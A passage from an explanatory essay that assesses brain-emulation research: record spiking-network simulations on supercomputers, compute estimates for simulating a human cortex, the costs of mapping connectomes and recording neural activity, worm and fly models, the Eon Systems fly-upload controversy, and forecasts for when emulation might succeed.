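3. They drew individual connections at random, using these probabilities. Within the cortex, the connections also followed a standard pattern for the different layers.
4. They calculated the blood-oxygen signal that the network's firing would cause, and adjusted the strength of the synapses until this signal followed the one recorded by functional MRI, a type of scan that tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity.

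The scans show bundles of fibres, not synapses, so the network can resemble the author's brain only in its large-scale wiring. They don't even show which way signals travel along a fibre.

The network also has far fewer connections than a brain. Its cortical neurons have 1,000 inputs on average and its cerebellar neurons have 100, for a total of about 24 trillion. That is almost exactly half of the 47.8 trillion synapses that Lu and colleagues report. They may have counted each connection twice, since the model has two types of excitatory synapse and two types of inhibitory one. Even the higher figure works out to about 560 synapses per neuron, compared with 1,200 to 12,000 in a real brain.

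The simulation took 65 seconds for each second of brain time when neurons fired 7 times a second, 79 seconds when they fired 15 times and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. Increasing the number of spikes more than fourfold less than doubled the running time. A straight line through the three results suggests that the program would need nearly 50 seconds even if no neuron fired. At the lowest firing rate, the program must have spent most of its time on work that doesn't depend on the number of spikes, such as updating neurons and synchronizing the chips.

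Lu and colleagues tested the software by running a small network both inside the large one and separately on ordinary processors. The spike times matched to the millisecond. Using time steps of one millisecond instead of one microsecond changed the neurons' voltages by about 5 percent over one second, and the error tended to grow in longer runs. The error was acceptable for their purpose because a functional MRI scan takes only one reading every 0.8 seconds.

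### What the match with the brain scans means

When the author was at rest, the simulated blood-oxygen signal had an average correlation of 0.93 with the real one. The program kept adjusting synaptic strengths to follow the same scan, so the high correlation is weak evidence that the simulated neurons behave like the author's. It shows that the model has enough adjustable parameters to follow the signal.

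The size of the network hardly mattered either. Lu and colleagues fitted the synaptic strengths on a network of 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, then used the results to build the full network of 86 billion. They found that networks of any larger size gave highly consistent blood-oxygen signals. A model with 1/430 as many neurons can therefore pass this test, so the test can't show what the other 85.8 billion contribute.

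The most interesting experiment involved a task. The author looked at pictures in the scanner and rated how pleasant each one was from 0 to 10. The team then:

1. estimated from his scans what input currents would reproduce the activity in his primary visual cortex;
2. fed those currents into the same region of the simulated brain and let the activity spread;
3. trained a simple statistical model to predict his ratings from his real brain activity;
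4. applied that model to the simulated activity.

The predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.575 with the author's real ones over 30 trials, so they accounted for about a third of the variation. The network's input came from his visual cortex rather than directly from the pictures, and the network did not produce the ratings itself. That input may already have carried information about how much he liked a picture. Predicting the ratings directly from it would show whether passing it through 86 billion simulated neurons helped.

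The spread of activity is better evidence, since the team fitted only the visual region to the task. The average correlation with the real scans was over 0.98 in that region and about 0.5 across the brain. It varied from 0.35 in the brainstem to 0.79 in the cerebellum, and was higher in regions with more connections to the visual input. The large-scale wiring therefore seems to carry some information about how activity spreads.

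Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a good fit to brain scans is limited evidence of the model's scientific value. They left out synaptic delays, learning and many types of receptor, and warn that these omissions could make the network's activity differ from a real brain's. But Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, consider the simulation the first of its size to combine measured biological constraints with a cognitive task.

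### LineShine and JUPITER

The network simulated on LineShine in 2026 has about twice as many synapses as the Fudan network and includes signal delays. Feng and colleagues also derived its wiring from brain scans, using 19,968 voxels. They left out learning because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain.

The researchers report that the main part of the run took about 2,900 seconds, but not how much brain time it simulated, so the slowdown factor can't be calculated. Estimating it from the number of operations would require a separate assumption about how many operations the program needs to simulate one second of brain time.

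The run mainly tested whether the software worked efficiently on a very large machine. With four times as many nodes, the whole-brain model ran almost 3.8 times as fast. Feng and colleagues also simulated normal and epileptic activity, and they show the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four cortical voxels. In the epileptic version, the excitatory neurons fire in more irregular clusters and the inhibitory neurons follow them less closely. This looks plausible, but only one in 15 million of the network's neurons are shown. Feng and colleagues acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of simulations like theirs and functional MRI signals. They hope better models of blood flow will reduce it.

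In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) write that their results indicate a network the size of the human cerebral cortex "can be reached" on Germany's JUPITER, which they describe as an upcoming machine. Press reports have made this work sound further along than it is. Futurism's *Computer Brain* says researchers demonstrated that such a network could run on JUPITER.

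Tests of how well the method scales ran on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, with up to 1,024 graphics chips. Each chip held 225,000 neurons and 2.53 billion synapses, so the largest simulated network had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses. Tests of bigger networks used a dry run, in which each process builds its own part of the network without contacting the others, so four processes can build their parts as if thousands more existed. The dry run shows how much memory a chip needs and how long construction takes, but it can't measure a slowdown factor because no spikes travel through the network.

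At the number of synapses per chip in those tests, simulating 10^14 synapses would take about 39,500 chips, or fewer if each chip had more memory. The test network connects neurons at random and lacks the regions of a real cortex.

The same software also runs a more realistic model, which represents 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses. On 32 graphics chips, the model runs about 15 times slower than real time. Building the network on the graphics chips themselves cut the setup time from 686 seconds to 56. The time saved adds up because researchers often run a model many times with different settings.

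Markus Diesmann, a researcher on the JUPITER work, told New Scientist that large networks can do "qualitatively different things than small ones", according to Futurism. The Fudan results don't contradict him, since blood-oxygen signals could easily fail to show such differences, but confirming his claim will require a measurement that does show them. A University of Sussex researcher was more cautious in the same article, saying "We can't actually build brains".

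Smaller models can sometimes provide stronger tests. *Multi scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (2025) describes a network with 3.47 million neurons and 42.8 billion synapses, or about 12,300 per neuron. The model combines data from brain scans and electron microscopy with maps of cell layers and the shapes of human neurons. When connections within and between areas had the same strength, neither the neurons' firing nor the links in activity between areas matched experiments, so the team could reject that version. Strengthening the connections between areas brought the firing statistics into line with recordings from people's medial frontal cortex.

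### A mouse cortex in detail

The mouse simulation on Fugaku, presented at the SC25 supercomputing conference in November 2025, has about a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain. But it is far more detailed than the human-scale runs because its neurons have branches made of many compartments.

The Allen Institute in Seattle supplied the biological data from its atlases of mouse cell types and connections. The model covers 86 connected regions. Its wiring is based on much better data than MRI scans, but it does not reproduce the connectome of any individual mouse. Researchers have built models from real connectomes only for much smaller brains, such as the fruit fly's.

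The institute says the simulated cortex is in a resting state, and hopes to use the model to study how seizures spread or how Alzheimer's disease damages a network. Its announcement gives no results from such studies. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the project at the institute, called it "a technical milestone". His colleague Tadashi Yamazaki, of Japan's University of Electro-Communications, called it "only the first step".

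The published accounts give an estimated speed of 7.31 petaflops, about 1.8 percent of what the same nodes would reach on the HPL benchmark. The slowdown is less certain. A blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), gives a figure of about 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, but neither the institute's announcement nor Feng and colleagues' summary of the work includes it.

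### From a mouse cortex to a human one

These figures allow a rough estimate of the computer that a human cortex would need at the same level of detail. It rests on four assumptions:

- The slowdown of 32 and the speed of 7.31 petaflops come from the same run.
- A human neuron needs as much computation as a mouse neuron.
- The amount of work grows in proportion to the number of neurons.
- A larger machine would be as efficient as Fugaku.

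The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, 1,800 times as many as the simulated mouse cortex. Simulating it in real time would also require a 32-fold increase in speed, for a combined factor of about 57,000. Multiplying the 7.31 petaflops by this factor gives the arithmetic the program would have to do each second, and multiplying the nodes' HPL speed, about 405 petaflops, gives the HPL rating the machine would need.

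| Simulation | Arithmetic actually done (zettaflops) | HPL speed of the machine (zettaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| Human cortex, 32 times slower than real time | 0.013 | 0.7 |
| Human cortex in real time | 0.4 | 23 |
| The same, if the work grows with the number of synapses | 0.9 | 50 |
| Whole human brain in real time | 2.2 | 124 |

Simulating a human cortex in real time therefore takes close to a zettaflop of useful arithmetic, but the computer would need a much higher peak speed. At Fugaku's efficiency, a one-zettaflop computer would run the cortex about 23 times slower than real time, which is roughly how fast Fugaku runs the mouse cortex today.

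The mouse simulation's operation count also agrees fairly well with the earlier theoretical estimates. It does about 26 billion operations per neuron for each second of brain time, roughly twice the estimate for a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron with 10,000 compartments. The model may well have fewer compartments and do more work in each, so the agreement doesn't show that 10,000 is the right number.

Some assumptions probably make the estimate too low. Human neurons have larger branching trees, so they would need more compartments. They also have more synapses, about 6,000 per neuron if the human cortex has 10^14 in total, compared with 2,900 in the mouse model. The third row of the table allows for this by scaling the work with synapses instead of neurons.

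The whole-brain figure is probably too high, because most of the other 70 billion neurons are in the cerebellum. The great majority of those are tiny cells with few branches and inputs, so simulating them would take much less computation than simulating neurons in the cortex.

A future machine could be more or less efficient. A computer designed around memory bandwidth might reach well over 1.8 percent of its HPL speed, which would bring the requirement closer to a zettaflop. But the network would be 1,800 times larger, and exchanging spikes across it would take longer.

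Reaching real time is the hardest part of the estimate, because adding nodes may not make the simulation 32 times faster. Each Fugaku node simulated only about 62 neurons on 48 cores, or little more than one neuron per core. Spreading the work over 32 times as many nodes would leave about two neurons on each. The cores would then have to split each neuron's branches among them and exchange voltages at every time step, and the exchange could take longer than the calculation. Faster cores would avoid this problem, but clock speeds are barely rising.

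A slower simulation avoids this problem. If each simulated second could take 32 seconds to run, the machine could keep the same number of neurons on each node and use 1,800 times as many nodes, about 260 million. Nobody could build that from today's parts at a reasonable cost, but it is a simpler engineering problem than simulating a brain in real time.

### What a zettaflop would add

The third premise of the zettaflop argument looks sound for networks of point neurons. Wang and Aimone estimate that the Fudan run used about a tenth of the speed of an exaflop machine. If the simulation's speed rose in proportion to the hardware, running it in real time would take 6.5 exaflops, three times LineShine's record.

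The brain may have about 20 times as many synapses as that network. Lu and colleagues found that ten times as many synapses needed about nine times the hardware, so 10^15 synapses would raise the requirement to roughly 120 exaflops, still only about an eighth of a zettaflop. This estimate doesn't include learning, and it assumes that adding hardware keeps making the simulation faster.

LineShine's results suggest that this last assumption would fail with today's nodes. The last doubling of nodes, to 18,432, made the half-brain model run only about 1.5 times as fast. A whole-brain model on about 37,000 nodes would have the same number of neurons per node, so its efficiency would probably fall in much the same way. A zettaflop machine made of 455 LineShines would have more than 10 million nodes. It could hold a very large network, but it would run a single brain far less than 455 times as fast.

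Wang and Aimone point out that learning takes seconds or longer and many neurological disorders develop over weeks or months, so researchers would ideally run simulations much faster than real time. Simulating a month of brain activity takes more than five years at 65 times slower than real time, but would take about eight hours at 93 times faster than real time, the limit set by LineShine's network delay.

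The other use for a zettaflop machine is to simulate the brain in more detail. Wang and Aimone expect that adding learning and branches to simulations could eventually make neurons take more computation than synapses, and the mouse results support this. A zettaflop machine could probably simulate a human cortex with branching neurons at a usable speed, which no existing supercomputer could do.

None of the record runs shows whether that detail is necessary. Zanichelli and colleagues call the human-scale runs feasibility studies with simplified biology, and point out that brain emulation still has no standard tests of success. They want future models to predict how a brain responds when researchers disturb it, and how the body then behaves. The record runs show that computers can simulate networks of this size, but a network of 86 billion neurons could pass every software test described here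 without working like a brain.

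## What a fast computer does not supply: wiring, parameters and tests

Scientists cannot yet emulate even the simplest brains, although their computers are fast enough. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. According to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), a single chip of the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Forty years later, nobody has a model that reproduces more than a small part of what a worm does. The fourth premise of the zettaflop argument, that speed is what is missing, is therefore false for the worm. It is also false for the fruit fly.

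A brain model also needs a map of the connections, values for the properties of the cells and synapses, and recordings from living animals to test it against. Computers can help process these data, but someone has to collect them first.

### Wiring diagrams and what they cost

To map a brain's wiring, researchers fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes splits one neuron into several or merges several into one, and people have to correct these errors by hand. Complete maps, or connectomes, exist only for small animals. Most of the figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

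| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About ten connectomes |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete brains of both sexes, some with the nerve cord |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Several brains imaged, with the tracing still being corrected |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain |

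Even the human sample is mostly unchecked. Software identified about 16,000 cells in it, and people have fully corrected 104 of them.

The first worm connectome cost about $5 million in today's money, or $16,500 per neuron. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs roughly $100 per neuron, or $10 million for a brain. Much of the saving is in human labour. In 2018, reconstructing one fruit fly neuron took an average of 11.2 hours of work, and a later project cut the checking to 19 minutes per neuron.

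Mouse neurons are much larger and have more branches. Schons estimates that checking each one takes 40 hours or more and costs about $1,000. Checking the whole brain would then cost $70 billion and take 1.4 million working years. A 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, gave a lower estimate of $7 billion to $21 billion for checking. It also estimated $200 million to $300 million for imaging and up to 17 years of work.

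Schons now thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years and cost $100 million, though in the same essay he also puts the cost in the low hundreds of millions. He expects the saving to come from three recent techniques. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to as much as twenty times its size, so ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses. Protein barcodes give each neuron its own colour, making it easier to follow. PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research, rejects tracings that don't look like real neurons. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain with any of these techniques.

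For a human brain, Schons multiplies the mouse figure by 1,000, which gives about $100 billion for the first connectome and tens of billions for each later one. These estimates may be too low, because a human brain has 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and more than 2,000 times the volume. The images alone would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes before compression.

### Why wiring does not fix the parameters

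A connectome records which neurons connect and through how many synapses. Electron microscope images show little of the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly a synapse acts or how easily a neuron fires. Even a simple model neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable values, according to Schons, and a detailed one can have millions.

The best-known model of the whole fly brain, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, deals with this by treating all neurons alike. Each has a voltage v and an input g, which follow two equations:

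τ_m dv/dt = v₀ − v + g and τ_s dg/dt = −g

A neuron rests at a voltage v₀ of −52 millivolts and fires at −45. The voltage responds over a time τ_m of 20 milliseconds, and the input fades over a time τ_s of 5 milliseconds. A spike that arrives through n synapses raises g by 0.275 × n millivolts if the sending neuron is excitatory and lowers it by the same amount if it is inhibitory. Solving the equations shows that one excitatory synapse raises the voltage by at most 0.043 millivolts, so about 160 must act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

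The team chose 0.275 to make one feeding circuit respond correctly, then used it for all 50 million synapses. Real synapses vary in strength, so a single value can only be a rough average.

When researchers adjust a model to match a recording of a brain's activity, many different settings can fit equally well. Suppose neurons A and B both excite neuron C and always fire together during the recording. The recording then reveals only the combined strength of the two connections. Strengths of 1 and 9 fit it as well as 5 and 5, but if A later fires alone, its effect on C is five times as large in the second model as in the first. To tell the models apart, researchers have to make A fire by itself, because recording more of the same behaviour would only show A and B firing together again.

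This happens in realistic circuits too. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that controls a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Versions with very different synapses and ion channels produced almost the same rhythm.

Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want far more experiments that switch individual neurons on and off. In one study, researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured the effect across 23,433 pairs of cells. Signals often spread differently than expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. A fruit fly has nearly 20 billion possible pairs of neurons, but only about 0.01 percent are connected. If unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other, researchers would have to measure only about two million pairs.

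Some circuits are less sensitive to these unknown values. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) cites a model of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. The model worked over a wide range of parameters, so the circuit's wiring seems to determine most of what it does, but nobody knows how much of a brain is like this.

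### Recordings to test a model against

No one has recorded every spike from even 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain. Electrodes can detect single spikes, but usually from a few thousand cells at most. Calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow under a microscope, covers many more cells but is usually too slow to separate one spike from the next.

The most complete recordings are from larval zebrafish, where microscopes have followed about 80 percent of the brain at roughly one reading per second. In worms, the best recordings cover about half of the neurons. One study recorded around 150 neurons in the heads of freely moving worms, in 16-minute sessions at 1.7 readings per second. In mice, the largest recordings cover about a million neurons, little more than 1 percent of the brain.

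Schons estimates that a full recording would need 200 readings per second from each neuron. That is 14 billion readings per second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. Today's best optical methods take about 20 million per second, so they would have to improve 700-fold for the mouse and 860,000-fold for the human.

Such improvements may not be possible in large brains. Light scatters in deep tissue, electrodes damage it, and the animal has to stay alive. Researchers can slice a dead brain and photograph the slices on many microscopes over years, but they can't divide up the recording of a living brain this way. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

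One study of worms gives a rough idea of how much data a model might need. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions were good for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. If errors kept falling at the rate the team saw as it added data, good predictions for 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. This estimate extrapolates a long way from a short trend, and a better program might need less data, but the limit has little to do with computing speed.

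### What worm models can do

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, tried to simulate the worm from its ion channels up to its movements. Researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the team borrowed values from other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass only from the nervous system to the body, so it can't react to touch or smell.

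BAAIWorm, a worm simulation published in 2024, connects a model nervous system and body in a closed loop. It has 136 detailed neurons with 14 types of ion channel, and a soft body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm moves towards an attractive chemical in a zigzag path, as a real worm does. However, the team checked its model neurons against electrical recordings from only five real neurons, and assigned parameters to the others by their function. It searched for synapse strengths that reproduced recorded activity, but this method can find just one of many sets of strengths that would do so.

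BAAIWorm leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and nearly all of its behaviour. Real worms search for food, sleep, mate and learn which smells to avoid. They also use more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that no model yet includes.

It is also unclear which worm to copy, because up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. A successful model might have to show which of these differences matter.

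### What fly models can do

Shiu's model correctly predicted 91 percent of 164 experimental results, mainly about which neurons control feeding and grooming. This is an achievement for a model with one adjusted parameter, but the model isn't a working fly. Its neurons are silent unless researchers stimulate them, and it doesn't learn, fly or court a mate.

Minnick and colleagues applied the same equations and parameters to the connectome of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, a network of 172,433 neurons. They tested 15 pathways that biologists already understood, switching on one group of neurons in each and observing its target. Seven pathways responded as expected and stopped doing so when the team shuffled the wiring. For example, sugar-sensing neurons activated the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and bitter-sensing neurons suppressed this response.

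Several of the failures came from information missing from the connectome. A large neuron called the giant fibre triggers a fly's escape jump, but the connectome shows only 13 synapses between it and the motor neurons it controls, counting both sides of the body, which is far too few to make them fire. In a living fly, electrical contacts called gap junctions also join these cells, but the connectome doesn't record them. The pathway worked once the team added a connection by hand.

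The model had a different problem with smell. An odour normally activates 5 to 10 percent of a fly's Kenyon cells, which help it learn about smells. In the model, each of two test odours activated 68 percent of them, and the cells kept firing after the odour was gone. Reducing one class of synapse to 15 percent of its assumed strength brought the activity close to the normal range.

The team then connected the network to a simulated body and released it among walls and sources of odour. It reached 95 percent of the sources, compared with 18 percent when the network's wiring was shuffled. However, a hand-written rule set the turning direction from the difference in odour between left and right. The network's main contribution was a single number for how attractive the odour was. The body model generated the walking pattern, and the network controlled the size of the steps.

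When the researchers removed the mushroom body, the 4,608-neuron region that produces this number, the fly stopped finding odours. When they replaced its output with a constant, the fly again reached every source in the test arena. This kind of navigation therefore requires very little of the brain model, so success at it is weak evidence that the rest of the model works.

The learning experiment was harder to pass. The team paired an odour with a simulated punishment that weakened the synapses leading out of the Kenyon cells, and afterwards none of 20 flies approached the odour. But in the original network, punishment without any odour had almost the same effect, so the flies had not learned to connect the two. They learned the connection only in the version with the weakened class of synapses.

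Training the connection between brain and body can conceal faults like these. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the fly connectome in the controller of a simulated body. But Minnick and colleagues cite an experiment in which a worm's connectome, connected through a trained decoder, made a fly's body walk like a fly, so realistic walking is poor evidence of a realistic brain. *The cyborg fly* (2026), which describes another embodied model, summarises its results in its subtitle as "reflexes survive engineered actuators, coordination needs stand-ins".

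In March 2026 a video of a simulated fly from the startup Eon Systems drew millions of views. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the fly's simulated brain had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, Eon's chief executive seemingly confirmed that the company had uploaded a fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* recounts that neuroscientists asked how the brain could control the body without a model of the nerve cord. Eon then explained that it had combined existing models of the brain and body.

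In a comment quoted in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, wrote that he had advised the company not to claim an upload without "damn good evidence". Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted the comment. Carboncopies has called for agreed definitions and tests of success. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) discloses that Shiu, who co-wrote it, owns shares in Eon.

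### The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at the Swiss university EPFL, with a supercomputer from IBM. In 2009 he told a conference audience that scientists could build a human brain within ten years. The project's main result, published in 2015, was a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons in less than a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. The team had no connectome to work from, so they inferred the connections from the shapes and positions of the cells. The model reproduced several patterns of activity seen in laboratory experiments. Blue Brain ended in 2024 without simulating a human brain.

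Markram also helped found the European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013. According to *The fly in the digital machine* (2026), the project promised to simulate a human brain within a decade and attracted $1 billion in funding. In 2014 about 750 neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising it. The project closed in 2023 without simulating a human brain, but it produced brain atlases and EBRAINS, a shared platform for data and software, and supported the development of neuromorphic computers such as SpiNNaker.

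In 2022, a year before Markram's target date, Frontier reached the exaflop he had asked for. The project didn't have a machine like that of its own, and the biological data it needed still weren't available by the target date.

### How far computing can fill the gaps

Faster computers can still help with all three shortages. The case is strongest for mapping the wiring, where software has already made the fruit fly connectomes possible. Schons reports that PATHFINDER reduces human checking by a factor of about 80, which would cut the time per mouse neuron from 40 hours to half an hour. Zanichelli and colleagues think such methods make it affordable to map a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain. At half an hour per neuron, a whole mouse brain would still need about 17,500 working years of checking, so the software has to improve much more.

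A zettaflop computer could speed up the tracing of a human connectome, but only after somebody had sliced and imaged the brain. A scan at a resolution of 10 nanometres would contain at least 10^21 voxels. If tracing took a million operations per voxel, an illustrative figure, it would take LineShine about 14 years and a zettaflop computer under two weeks. The work would also suit the low-precision arithmetic of AI clusters.

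Researchers have also had some success in fitting parameters by computer. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) trained a model of the fly's visual system, with about 45,000 neurons, to detect motion in film clips. The model reproduced known responses of real neurons, including cells that respond to movement in one direction. The team could use the same parameter values for every cell of a given type because the fly's visual system repeats the same small circuit hundreds of times, but most brain regions are less regular.

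Researchers trained a program to predict a zebrafish's neural activity, but they had only about 1.4 hours of recordings from some 70,000 neurons. The program predicted the next moment more accurately than later ones, and training it first on data from two other fish did not improve its predictions. A larger computer can search more combinations of parameters, but when several fit the data equally well, it can't determine which is correct.

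Trial and error can show which biological details matter. Minnick and colleagues, for example, weakened one class of synapse and saw more normal responses to smell. They knew the responses were more normal only because other researchers had measured smell responses in real flies.

A more ambitious idea is to predict how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules. Researchers would learn the rules in small animals and apply them to human brains, which are too large to record in full. This could greatly reduce the need for recordings, but Schons calls the approach speculative, and Zanichelli and colleagues call it an unsolved problem.

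### When emulation might come

People who work on brain emulation mostly expect it to succeed within decades. Schons, who led the 2025 report, gives these optimistic estimates:

| Emulation | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | About $100 million | Within three to eight years |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s |
| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s |

He adds that the mouse and human emulations could easily cost ten times as much, and that the human one could take another 20 to 50 years. His budget for the human emulation is lower than the $100 billion he estimates for the first human connectome alone, so he must be assuming that mapping will become cheaper. The emulation would combine data from many people and would not preserve any one person's memories or personality.

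The Allen Institute also says human emulation is a matter of "when, not if" and is probably a few decades away. It warns that gaps in what scientists know about individual neurons could remain even with vastly more computing power. The institute's Anton Arkhipov co-wrote the report with Schons, so the institute's forecast is not independent.

Others doubt that emulation is possible at all. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued since 1989 that human understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can calculate. If he is right, a zettaflop computer won't help, but few neuroscientists share his view. A more practical concern is that a faithful model might need more molecular detail than anyone could measure. Schons accepts that accurately modeling a neuron might require hundreds of molecular labels.

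Some people expect AI to match human abilities before anyone emulates a brain. Schons became interested in emulation because he thought it could make advanced AI safer, but he is now less sure, given how fast AI is developing. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, according to the 2025 report. Colossus 2 alone cost an estimated $35.8 billion, within the range of Schons's optimistic budget for a human emulation. Computing on this scale has gone to AI models that do not copy the brain.
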